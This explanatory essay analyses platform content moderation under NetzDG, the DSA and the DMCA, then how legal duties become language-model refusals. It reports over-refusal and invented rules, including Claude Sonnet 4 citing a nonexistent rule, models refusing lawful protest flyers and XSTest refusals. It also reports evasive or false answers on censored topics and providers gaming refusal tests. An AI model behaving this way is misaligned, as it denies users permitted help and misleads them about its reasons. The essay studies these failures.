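Companies also use reviewers' decisions to train classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. YouTube's classifiers learn to flag new videos from examples that reviewers have removed. The label on each example in effect means that the video broke YouTube's own rules, not that it was unlawful in a country such as Germany. If reviewers have regularly mistaken a certain kind of satire for a threat, the classifier will learn the same mistake. The classifier gives each new video a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to send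 the video to a reviewer. A platform can also set a higher score at which the software removes a post automatically.

Finally, the person who posted the content may appeal. When YouTube removed a video under its own rules, it offered the uploader a review under those same rules, so an uploader who could prove the video was lawful might still lose.

### What an error costs the platform and the public

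The formula for the melanoma detector's threshold also gives a platform's threshold for removing posts. Let p be the probability that a post is unlawful, K the expected penalty for keeping an unlawful post, and D the company's loss from deleting a lawful one. Deleting the post is cheaper for the company, on average, when p exceeds D / (D + K). Suppose a lawful post is worth €1 to the company in advertising and goodwill, so D is €1. Suppose also that the authorities penalise one in 1,000 of the unlawful posts it keeps, at €99,000 each, so K is €99. The company then minimises its expected loss by deleting any post with more than a 1 / (1 + 99) = 1% chance of being unlawful.

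The best removal threshold for the public may be different. If removing a lawful post and leaving an unlawful one online each do €50 of harm, removal reduces expected harm to the public only when the post is more than 50% likely to be unlawful.

Suppose users report 10,000 posts. Of these, 6,000 have a 0.5% chance of being unlawful, 3,000 have a 5% chance, 700 have a 30% chance and 300 have a 90% chance.

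| | Delete above 1% | Delete above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts deleted | 4,000 | 300 |
| Lawful posts deleted | 3,370 | 30 |
| Unlawful posts left online | 30 | 390 |
| Cost to the company | €6,340 | €38,640 |
| Cost to the public | €170,000 | €21,000 |

The lower threshold saves the company €32,300 but costs the public €149,000. Even if the company reads the law and estimates every probability correctly, it may delete more than 100 times as many lawful posts as the public would want.

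The 50% figure would not suit every offence. If leaving a credible threat online is ten times as bad as deleting a harmless post, the public's threshold falls to about 9%. A real company would also struggle to calculate K, because NetzDG fines punished systematic failures, so a single wrong decision might not lead to a fine. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a company's errors better than it predicts the exact threshold the company will choose.

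### Three ways to design the duty

US copyright law, NetzDG and the DSA affect these costs differently. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a hosting service from liability for its users' copyright infringements if it responds quickly to copyright owners' notices.

| | DMCA, section 512 | NetzDG | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act on a notice | "Expeditiously" | 24 hours or, usually, seven days | "Timely", with no general deadline |
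| Risk of keeping unlawful content | Damages of up to $150,000 per work | Fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act |
| Author's remedy | Counter-notice | A second review, added in 2021 | Reasons, internal complaint and out-of-court settlement |
| Duty beyond individual posts | None of this kind | Reports every six months | Reports, and risk assessment by the largest platforms |

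The DSA requires platforms to give reasons for each restriction, including whether they consider the content illegal or only against their terms. Both the person who posted the material and the person who reported it can contest the decision (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The duty to make these measures "reasonable, proportionate and effective" is also vague.

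The remedies for authors could make wrongful deletions more expensive. In the invented example, if handling appeals raised the company's loss on each deleted lawful post from €1 to €11, its threshold would rise to 11 / (11 + 99) = 10%, and it would delete 520 lawful posts instead of 3,370. The remedies have this effect only if authors appeal and the platform restores their posts.

### Questionable copyright notices

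Users hardly ever contest a removal by sending a counter-notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and senders of copyright notices. Only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Services said that users knew little about copyright and feared a lawsuit. Even a successful counter-notice normally leaves the material offline for at least ten working days.

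The interviews also support the cost argument. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure about a claim, and four removed everything copyright owners asked them to. One described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". A service that wrongly keeps a work online risks damages of up to $150,000, but someone who knowingly sends a false notice owes only the damages the victim can prove.

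Urban and colleagues then examined the notices themselves, using a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from the more than 108 million that a public archive had received over six months in 2013. Trained law students and the researchers checked the requests by hand and found that 28.4% were of questionable validity. About one request in 25 clearly targeted the wrong material. For example, one sender looking for a song by the singer Usher asked Google to remove a link to the film *House of Usher*. About one in 14 targeted material that might be protected by fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

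A second sample contained 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses. Of these, 70.2% were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of them. Excluding that person's requests, 36.8% were questionable.

A post on a University of Akron blog dismissed the study as overblown and based on incomplete data. The data do have large gaps. Google had received over 99% of the notices, the archive did not cover YouTube, and the sample did not show how often services removed lawful material. A questionable request may also be valid. But the researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the material had disappeared, which happened in 26% of the first sample. Google helped fund the work, although the researchers said it did not direct their approach. The study is good evidence of poor requests to Google's search services in 2013, but weaker evidence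 about other services.

### What platforms removed under NetzDG

NetzDG required large platforms to publish figures twice a year, but this produced less useful evidence than it should have. In the first half of 2018, Twitter counted 264,818 complaints, YouTube 214,827 and Facebook only 886. Heldt attributes the difference mainly to the design of the forms. YouTube and Twitter included a NetzDG option in their usual reporting tools, while Facebook put its form behind a link beside its company information and warned users that false statements could be punishable.

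The law required an "easily recognisable" complaint procedure but did not specify where the button should go. Facebook's low figure is therefore weak evidence of how much unlawful content its users saw.

*German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2018) noted that platforms made most of the first removals under their own rules and did not explain individual decisions. YouTube told the German parliament that in 2018 it received about 465,800 complaints and removed or blocked 25.25% of the reported items, also mostly for breaking its own rules.

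According to Google's later figures, users and complaints bodies reported 233,440 items to YouTube in the second half of 2022, and YouTube removed or blocked 32,150 of them. It considered only 5,166 of these unlawful under NetzDG. The other 26,984, or 84% of the removals, had broken only YouTube's own rules.

These figures do not show that NetzDG caused the removals. YouTube might have deleted most of the 26,984 items without the law if users had reported them in the ordinary way. Or it might have broadened its house rules so reviewers could avoid difficult questions of German law. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how YouTube's rules and decisions would have developed without NetzDG.

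YouTube also kept 86% of the reported items online. Heldt concluded that the first reports did not show the widespread over-removal that critics had predicted. But the reports contain only the platforms' own judgements, and according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, the German government acknowledged in 2020 that it lacked the data to assess their quality.

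### Deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden

In *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech tried to assess removal decisions from outside the companies. Researchers monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media companies, politicians and parties, 20 in each of three countries. They collected comments every eight or ten minutes for two weeks in the summer of 2023 and found that 43,497 of the 1,276,731 disappeared. Legal experts then assessed random samples of the deleted comments under national law.

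| | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that platforms' fear of NetzDG fines could explain why so much of the content they removed in Germany was lawful. It concludes that removing lawful content may be a bigger problem than leaving unlawful content online.

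The figures do not support that comparison. The experts assessed only deleted comments, so nobody counted the unlawful ones that stayed online. The study also left out some of the most serious illegal material, including sexual images of children, because it focused on public debate.

The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page's administrators or the commenters themselves had deleted a comment. One of the lawful comments was a complaint about having to give birth in Sweden without an anaesthetic. A moderator may have removed it, or the commenter may have regretted sharing something so personal and deleted it.

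A lawful comment can also break a house rule unrelated to hate speech. The study counted spam as lawful, including advertisements for love spells and offers of €850,000 from strangers, and few people would want a platform to keep such comments. But on average, more than 56% of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, so spam explains only part of the result.

The link to NetzDG is weaker still. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook, which The Future of Free Speech cites, classed 98.9% of deleted comments as lawful, although Denmark had no such law. German Facebook pages also lost a smaller share of their comments than French ones. And the lawful share of deleted comments depends on how many unlawful comments people post on these pages. If Germans post fewer, the lawful share will be higher even if moderators in all three countries behave identically.

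### The DSA's database and appeals

The DSA has produced far more data. All but the smallest online platforms send their reasons for each restriction to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study, found that platforms based 99.8% of decisions on their own terms of service. Stieffatre reports for Agence Europe that the Commission put the figure at 99% for the first half of 2025.

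A platform can remove a death threat under its terms without deciding whether the threat was a crime, so these percentages do not mean that 99% of the removed content was lawful. The database form has a field for whether such content was also illegal. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined one real statement from each of 25 platforms and found that only five had "no" in this field, so the other 20 did not establish that the content was lawful. The sample is tiny and gives a small platform the same weight as a large one.

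Platforms also describe the broken rule in their own words. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, notes that the field for this has no predefined values. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's broad categories to platforms' actual terms. That could help researchers see which rule a platform applied, but they would still need the post to judge whether the platform applied it correctly.

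Appeals offer more direct evidence of mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. But users presumably contest the decisions they think they can win, so the error rate among all decisions could be much lower. A reversal also means only that the platform had misapplied its own rules or changed its mind, not that the content was lawful.

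People can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, but the body's decisions do not bind the platform. Stieffatre reports that these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions.

One of them, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). More than 3,300 were within its remit, and it had ruled on about 1,500. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that the Appeals Centre overturned over three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. This figure includes cases in which the platform did not send the Appeals Centre the content. The Appeals Centre often ruled for the user in such cases, so the figure partly measures platforms' cooperation rather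 than their accuracy.

YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. In its statement on the year to March 2026, the centre said that the share of cases in which platforms supplied the content had stopped rising. It rarely received the content behind account suspensions.

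Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, think the system is valuable but that platforms need stronger incentives to take part. Some of them work for another dispute body, so they have an interest in its growth. But their argument fits the cost model, because an appeal that a platform can ignore adds little to the cost to the platform of a wrongful deletion.

### Unlawful content left online

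Most of these studies start with content a platform has removed. Researchers would have to search the remaining posts to count the unlawful ones left up, which may be rare and hard to find.

The DSA requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) examines how to make that duty measurable. If a platform checks 1,000 removed posts and finds 950 unlawful, its precision is 95%. Precision doesn't measure recall, the share of all unlawful posts that the platform caught. If one post in 10,000 is unlawful, a random sample of 100,000 remaining posts would contain only about ten unlawful ones. To estimate recall reliably, a platform would have to sample more heavily from posts that its classifier scores as more likely to be unlawful.

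The appeals bodies provide some evidence of under-removal, because people who report a post can challenge a decision to keep it. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 70% of its cases about reported hate speech that had stayed online. The centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had then followed its decision and removed the content. The 70% figure covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech platforms miss. But the cases do show that a platform can delete too much of one kind of content and too little of another.

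The cost model can explain this too, particularly for advertising. Suppose an advertisement earns a platform €30 whether it is honest or a scam, and the expected penalty for keeping a scam is €40. Removing the advertisement saves the platform money only if the probability that it is a scam is above 75% (€30/€40). If the expected penalty falls below €30, the platform loses money by removing even an obvious scam.

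On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission found that millions of these advertisements had appeared on the two services and that users had seen them billions of times. It said Meta had not properly assessed the risk or taken effective measures, although the problem stayed much the same through the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still respond, and the Commission has not yet decided whether to impose a fine.

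The case shows how the systemic-risk duty differs from NetzDG. The Commission can object to weak checks on who advertises, or to poor tools for reporting scams, without proving that Meta misjudged any particular advertisement. Days earlier, Meta had avoided a fine by promising to simplify its reporting tools, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). The EU's technology chief said users had needed up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content. Facebook's NetzDG form had raised much the same problem eight years before.

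### Evidence that strict duties reduce harm

The best argument for strict duties is that hateful posts can lead to violence. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, tested whether NetzDG reduced attacks on refugees. They found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell more in places where more people were likely to have seen far-right social media posts, by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure.

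Jiménez Durán and colleagues also found that posts became less hateful after the law took effect. In the 2023 version of their paper, they estimated that the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees fell by 4%. Both versions compare changes over time between groups that the law should have affected to different degrees. This design removes the influence of events that affected everyone equally, such as a national fall in refugee numbers. The results would be misleading if something else had reduced hatred specifically among the more exposed groups at the same time.

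One per cent is a small effect, but the crimes include attacks on people, and a public that cares about them may want a threshold well below 50%. The study doesn't report how many lawful posts platforms deleted to achieve this effect, so nobody can use it to calculate whether the effect justified those deletions. Use of the moderated platforms increased, which weakens the common objection that strict moderation drives users away. If many people prefer a platform with less abuse, the company may gain from deleting hateful posts even without the threat of a fine.

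Müller and Schwarz (2025) conclude in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that moderation should follow existing law, with clear and narrow rules. NetzDG referred only to existing crimes, but YouTube still made most of its removals under its own broader rules. To make removals match the criminal law, a legislator would therefore also have to limit what platforms may delete under their own terms, including spam and abuse that most users are glad to have removed.

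Müller and Schwarz also suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. In the hostel example, the software might remove the call for arson but keep a complaint about asylum policy. A mistake would harm readers less, because they would still see most of a lawful post. But the post's author would appear to have written something they did not, and would need a way to reject the new version.

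## Legal duties as refusals by language models

Platforms delete or soften posts that people have already written, but the developer of a language model can act earlier by training the model to decline to write a post. The user then has no deleted post to appeal about, and may be unable to tell from the model's short apology whether a law, a company rule or an accident of training caused the refusal.

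### From a legal duty to a refusal

Suppose a developer wants to keep its chatbot from helping with fraud. Criminal law generally punishes people who knowingly help a fraudster. The developer starts with a usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the model. Its staff divide the policy into risk categories and define each one precisely enough that two reviewers would sort the same request the same way. The fraud category might cover any message that impersonates a bank and asks for a password, but not an explanation of how such messages work.

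Staff then write test questions for each category, including some the model should refuse, such as a request for a fake bank email, and some it should answer, such as a question about how to recognise one. They also write training examples that pair similar requests with the replies they want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers against the developer's written specification, and the developer uses the ratings to make later answers follow the specification more closely.

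An output filter adds a second check by blocking draft answers that too closely resemble prohibited ones. These filters range from crude ones, such as the name filters in ChatGPT, to elaborate ones, such as Meta's classifier Llama Guard. Kolt and colleagues trace Llama Guard's categories partly to legal ones such as violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. Finally, managers compare the test results with an acceptance threshold to decide whether to release the model.

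Turning a legal duty into a category of refused requests can remove the question of what the helper knew. A company's security trainer may want a fake bank email to teach colleagues caution, which is lawful. But the category covers any message that impersonates a bank and asks for a password, so the model refuses the trainer as it would a criminal. The developer could add an exception for training, but criminals would soon learn to claim that their emails were for training.

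Each additional check also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prohibited requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The model alone answers 50 of the prohibited requests and refuses 30 of the harmless ones. Adding a filter blocks 40 of the 50 prohibited answers, but also 20 answers to harmless requests. The number of prohibited requests answered falls to 10, while the number of harmless requests that fail rises to 50. A developer that worries more about liability than about annoying its users will add the filter, for the same reason that platforms delete lawful posts.

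### What developers publish about law

OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. The February 2025 version contained a rule to "comply with applicable laws", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), listed avoiding violations of law among the aims of its "root" instructions, which neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override. If two root principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction", so an unresolved conflict ends in a refusal. OpenAI also listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

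OpenAI does not want the model to refuse requests just because they seem distasteful. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

The article also says that the Model Spec does not cover every internal policy distinction or describe exactly how OpenAI trains its models, though legal staff are among the many employees who comment on it. Readers can therefore learn from the Spec that a model should not break the law, but it isn't meant to show how staff turned a particular statute into a risk category, or how many test questions a model may get wrong and still be released.

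It can also be hard to tell whether a law prompted a change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company clarified its principles on how models should interact with teenagers. Legal pressure on this subject is growing, but the entry names no law as the reason. In October 2025, OpenAI had promised further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws.

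The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's approach to law has probably not changed much.

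Anthropic has taken norms from less obvious legal texts. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original "constitution" for its Claude models included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The revised constitution no longer incorporates such texts.

Developers disclose least about how they handle laws that conflict with human rights. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that six large developers all tell users not to violate local laws. But the Board found it unclear what principles the companies apply when a local law bans speech that international law protects.

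### The lyrics agreement

A lawsuit can make a developer's commitments more specific. In October 2023 Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics without permission and that Claude reproduced the lyrics for users. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues.

In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement that settled the part of this request about Claude's output. Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to new models and products. It could change the guardrails as long as they did not become materially less effective. Publishers who found a failure could notify Anthropic, which had to investigate and reply but could decline to make a change. In March the judge rejected the rest of the request,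 which would have stopped Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued.

The case made existing guardrails hard to remove. It also replaced one vague duty with another, because the parties set no metric or threshold for "materially". If Claude reproduced lyrics in 10 of 1,000 tests and its successor did so in 14, the publishers could complain that failures had risen by 40%. Anthropic could reply that its guardrails still worked 98.6% of the time.

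Guardrails of this kind can also block lawful uses. For example, US law often permits a student to quote two lines of a song as fair use in order to discuss them in an essay. A filter can count the words that match a protected lyric but can't easily detect the student's purpose. The agreement gave publishers a way to report lyrics that got through, but students had no equivalent way to report a wrongful refusal.

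### China's pass marks for refusals

The Chinese technical standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, tests for both kinds of error. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The duties behind these refusals are vague and political. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content "harming the nation's image". A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before public release.

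The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But its introduction says that it supports this registration process, so providers have a strong reason to follow it. Its main figures are:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Risk types | 31 |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Questions for testing the model's content | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
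| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% refused in testing |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500, with at most 5% refused in testing |

The 90% requirement is in the main text. The list sizes and the pass marks for refusals come from an appendix of reference methods, so they bind providers less directly.

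Eight of the risk types, such as inciting separatism or harming the national image, concern "core socialist values". Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven cover harm to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

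A provider needs at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes, and could make them all about politics.

To check the 90% requirement, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also run an automated check on at least 1,000. The requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider can't pass by filtering a bad model's answers.

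### Why one bank of questions is not enough

A model that refused every question would be useless, like the melanoma program that always answers "no". It would still do very well on the first test, because refusals contain no separatism or defamation, and it would refuse 100% of the questions it must refuse.

The bank of questions that the model must not refuse tests whether it refuses too much. It covers subjects that a nervous provider might block altogether, including China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. There must be at least 20 questions on each. The main text also requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

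Assessors test at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. With 300 questions, the model passes if it wrongly refuses no more than 15. A model that refuses 7% of all such questions would refuse about 21 out of 300 on average, but it would still pass about one time in ten by chance.

The choice of questions probably matters more than luck. A provider that assesses itself can write its own question bank, and the standard prescribes the subjects of the questions but not their difficulty. "Which dynasty built the Forbidden City?" and "Why did the Great Leap Forward cause a famine?" are both about history. A model that answers the first and refuses the second could pass if its provider included enough questions like the first.

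Specialised models can lawfully refuse far more questions than general chatbots. A provider that makes a model for doctors may leave history out of the bank of questions to answer, but must then add it to the bank of questions to refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions in the second bank, so a doctor who asks which dynasty built the Forbidden City should get a refusal. This makes the model easier to check, because nobody has to verify what it would write about history, but the doctor loses a harmless answer that a general chatbot would have to give.

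Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the document, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies that build models know which tests are feasible, but they also gain from thresholds that their own products can meet. The preface does not record who proposed which figure. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

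### Refusal rates in Chinese models

Pan and Xu measured how Chinese models respond to political questions. They wrote 145 questions about events that China had censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations.

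When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models ranged from 0% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8% for a version of Llama 2. These rates are approximate because a program identified refusals by looking for short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I do not know". It could therefore count a reply as a refusal when the model lacked the information, although it agreed with human judgements more than 90% of the time.

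Chinese law is an obvious explanation for the gap, but Pan and Xu examined others. Chinese models might know less about these subjects because censors had already removed them from the Chinese web. If so, asking questions in English should have reduced refusals. It did, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese developers had weaker technology or different customers. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the models were simply worse.

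The timing also fits a legal explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. But it also has academic origins, which might explain its low refusal rate just as well. Pan and Xu caution that their study compares models at particular moments and does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

Models can also give evasive or false answers instead of refusing. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and left out the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The test for wrongful refusals in GB/T 45654-2025 would not catch the evasive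 answer about censorship, because the model did answer. A provider could therefore meet the 5% limit by training its model to be vague.

Pan and Xu tested seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. Chinese companies have released many stronger models since, and GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025. The figures therefore mostly describe how models behaved before the standard applied, and repeating the study could show whether the standard's limit on wrongful refusals has made any difference.

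### Protest flyers about foreign governments

A restrictive law may also affect users in countries where it does not apply. In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from six developers, five of them American. It asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical poem criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely use them. The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers located mainly in the United States.

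On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
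| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Some refusals cited the law. When the Board asked for a flyer about the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro declined to write one that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch. Other refusals cited rules that did not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but produced flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts at each.

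The reasons a language model gives for refusing are poor evidence of why it refused. The model generates them as plausible text, like the rest of its answer, and they may not match the actual cause. Users may still believe them. Someone who reads that Claude won't make flyers about any leader has no reason to suspect that it would make one about Trump.

The Board saw only the models' outputs, so it could not determine why they differed. A model may have learned from its training data to connect criticism of Thailand's king with danger, because texts about the country often mention people going to prison for insulting him. Developers may also have trained models to avoid putting people at risk, and the models may have applied that training too broadly. Or a company may have deliberately restricted some subjects, perhaps because it feared a government. Several of these causes could apply at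 once.

The results do not match the laws very closely. Taiwan protects political speech, but the models refused requests about it more often than those about any other permissive place. Turkey prosecutes people who insult its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five requested flyers about him. Google's two models also behaved very differently, although the company faces the same laws for both. A company-wide policy of obeying foreign speech laws would have produced a more regular pattern, so accidental effects of training seem likely to explain at least part of the difference.

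The experiment has other limits. The Board chose only ten places, wrote in English, switched off the cloud services' optional safety filters, and tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots that most people use. When it asked for political opinions, it found no significant difference between restrictive and permissive places, and the models declined 41% of the time for both. The gap thus appeared when the models had to produce criticism that somebody could use. Most models also refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems, for both groups of places.

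Even so, an accidental restriction can affect many people. Other companies build products on these models, so an Australian charity's writing assistant could refuse to help with a lawful protest outside the Saudi embassy without the charity knowing why. The Board recommends that companies tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer, and name the restriction and the country. A developer could do that for a rule it wrote down, but it would first have to discover the restrictions its model learned by accident.

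### Measuring over-refusal

Most of the requests for flyers and poems were harmless, so the Board's figures also measure over-refusal, which is how often models decline requests they should answer. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of countries almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each. A model can also write criticism of a government and still refuse many requests involving violence. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and poems, but they declined more than 70% of requests for material that satirised or justified violence.

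Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse both kinds. The version of Llama 2 tested with its original safety instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Developers have since made many models less sensitive to such words, so that figure mainly shows how severe the problem was.

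A low refusal score on one set of questions does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. A developer can train a model to answer every prompt about computer programs, yet the model may still refuse requests for flyers about the King of Cambodia. Test questions that nobody has used in training give a better estimate, but testers need to replace them often because developers learn from published tests.

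Researchers also define refusal in different ways. The Oversight Board counted a satirical poem without any criticism as a refusal, because it did not do what the user had asked. Pan and Xu looked for certain phrases in short replies, so they would have missed such a poem. Their refusal rates therefore aren't directly comparable with the Board's, even for models from the same company.

When few requests are prohibited, most of a model's refusals can be mistakes. Suppose a model refuses 95% of prohibited requests and 5% of harmless ones, as the Chinese pass marks allow. If 100 of 100,000 requests are prohibited, it refuses 95 of those and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes. The share of mistakes would be lower in practice, because most people ask for things like recipes and computer code, which a model is less likely to refuse than the sensitive questions in a test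 bank. But a developer that reports only how many prohibited requests its model refuses could still leave out almost everyone the model refuses.

### Legal alignment

One response to over-refusal is to have models reason about the law instead of matching requests to categories. Kolt and colleagues call the broader idea legal alignment. They propose that AI systems comply with the laws that would apply to a person doing the same thing, whether or not those laws bind AI systems. Models could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation when a rule is unclear, and developers could borrow legal structures such as an employee's duties to an employer.

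In the fraud example, such a model would not refuse every request for an email that impersonates a bank. It might ask the security trainer who would receive the message, because agency law sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification before acting. It could then write a training email that contained a harmless link and collected no real passwords.

Kolt and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide for models than a company's private rules. In a democracy, elected legislators make laws in public, and courts test them in real disputes and give reasons for their decisions. Developers write most specifications with little public involvement. California's law on frontier AI also gives the proposal some support, because it refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

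But someone has to decide whose law the model should follow. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the location of the user, the servers, the developer or the people whom an action affects. If a user in Australia asked for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand, Australian law would permit it, but a model that followed the law where the affected person lives would apply Thai law and refuse. A developer that chose the affected person's location could defend the Oversight Board's results as correct legal reasoning.

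Relying on the user's location would not solve the problem for users in Bangkok, because the model would then help enforce a law that violates international human rights. Kolt and colleagues base their argument largely on laws made through legitimate, democratic processes. A developer could have its model disregard other laws, but the developer would then have to judge which governments are legitimate. That would give a private company more of the power the proposal is meant to limit.

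Intent is difficult as well, because many offences depend on what a person knew or wanted. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts may not suit AI systems. The model also cannot verify what the user intends. If the security trainer is lying, it is not obvious whether the model "knowingly" helped a fraudster in the legal sense.

Better models may become very good at applying statutes, but some disagreements do not come from a lack of ability. Legal experts can disagree widely about whether the same system complies with the AI Act, as the credit-scoring example in *AIReg-Bench* showed. A model that applies one reading could repeat it in millions of conversations before any court has considered the question, whereas a judge's reading decides one case and a higher court can correct it.

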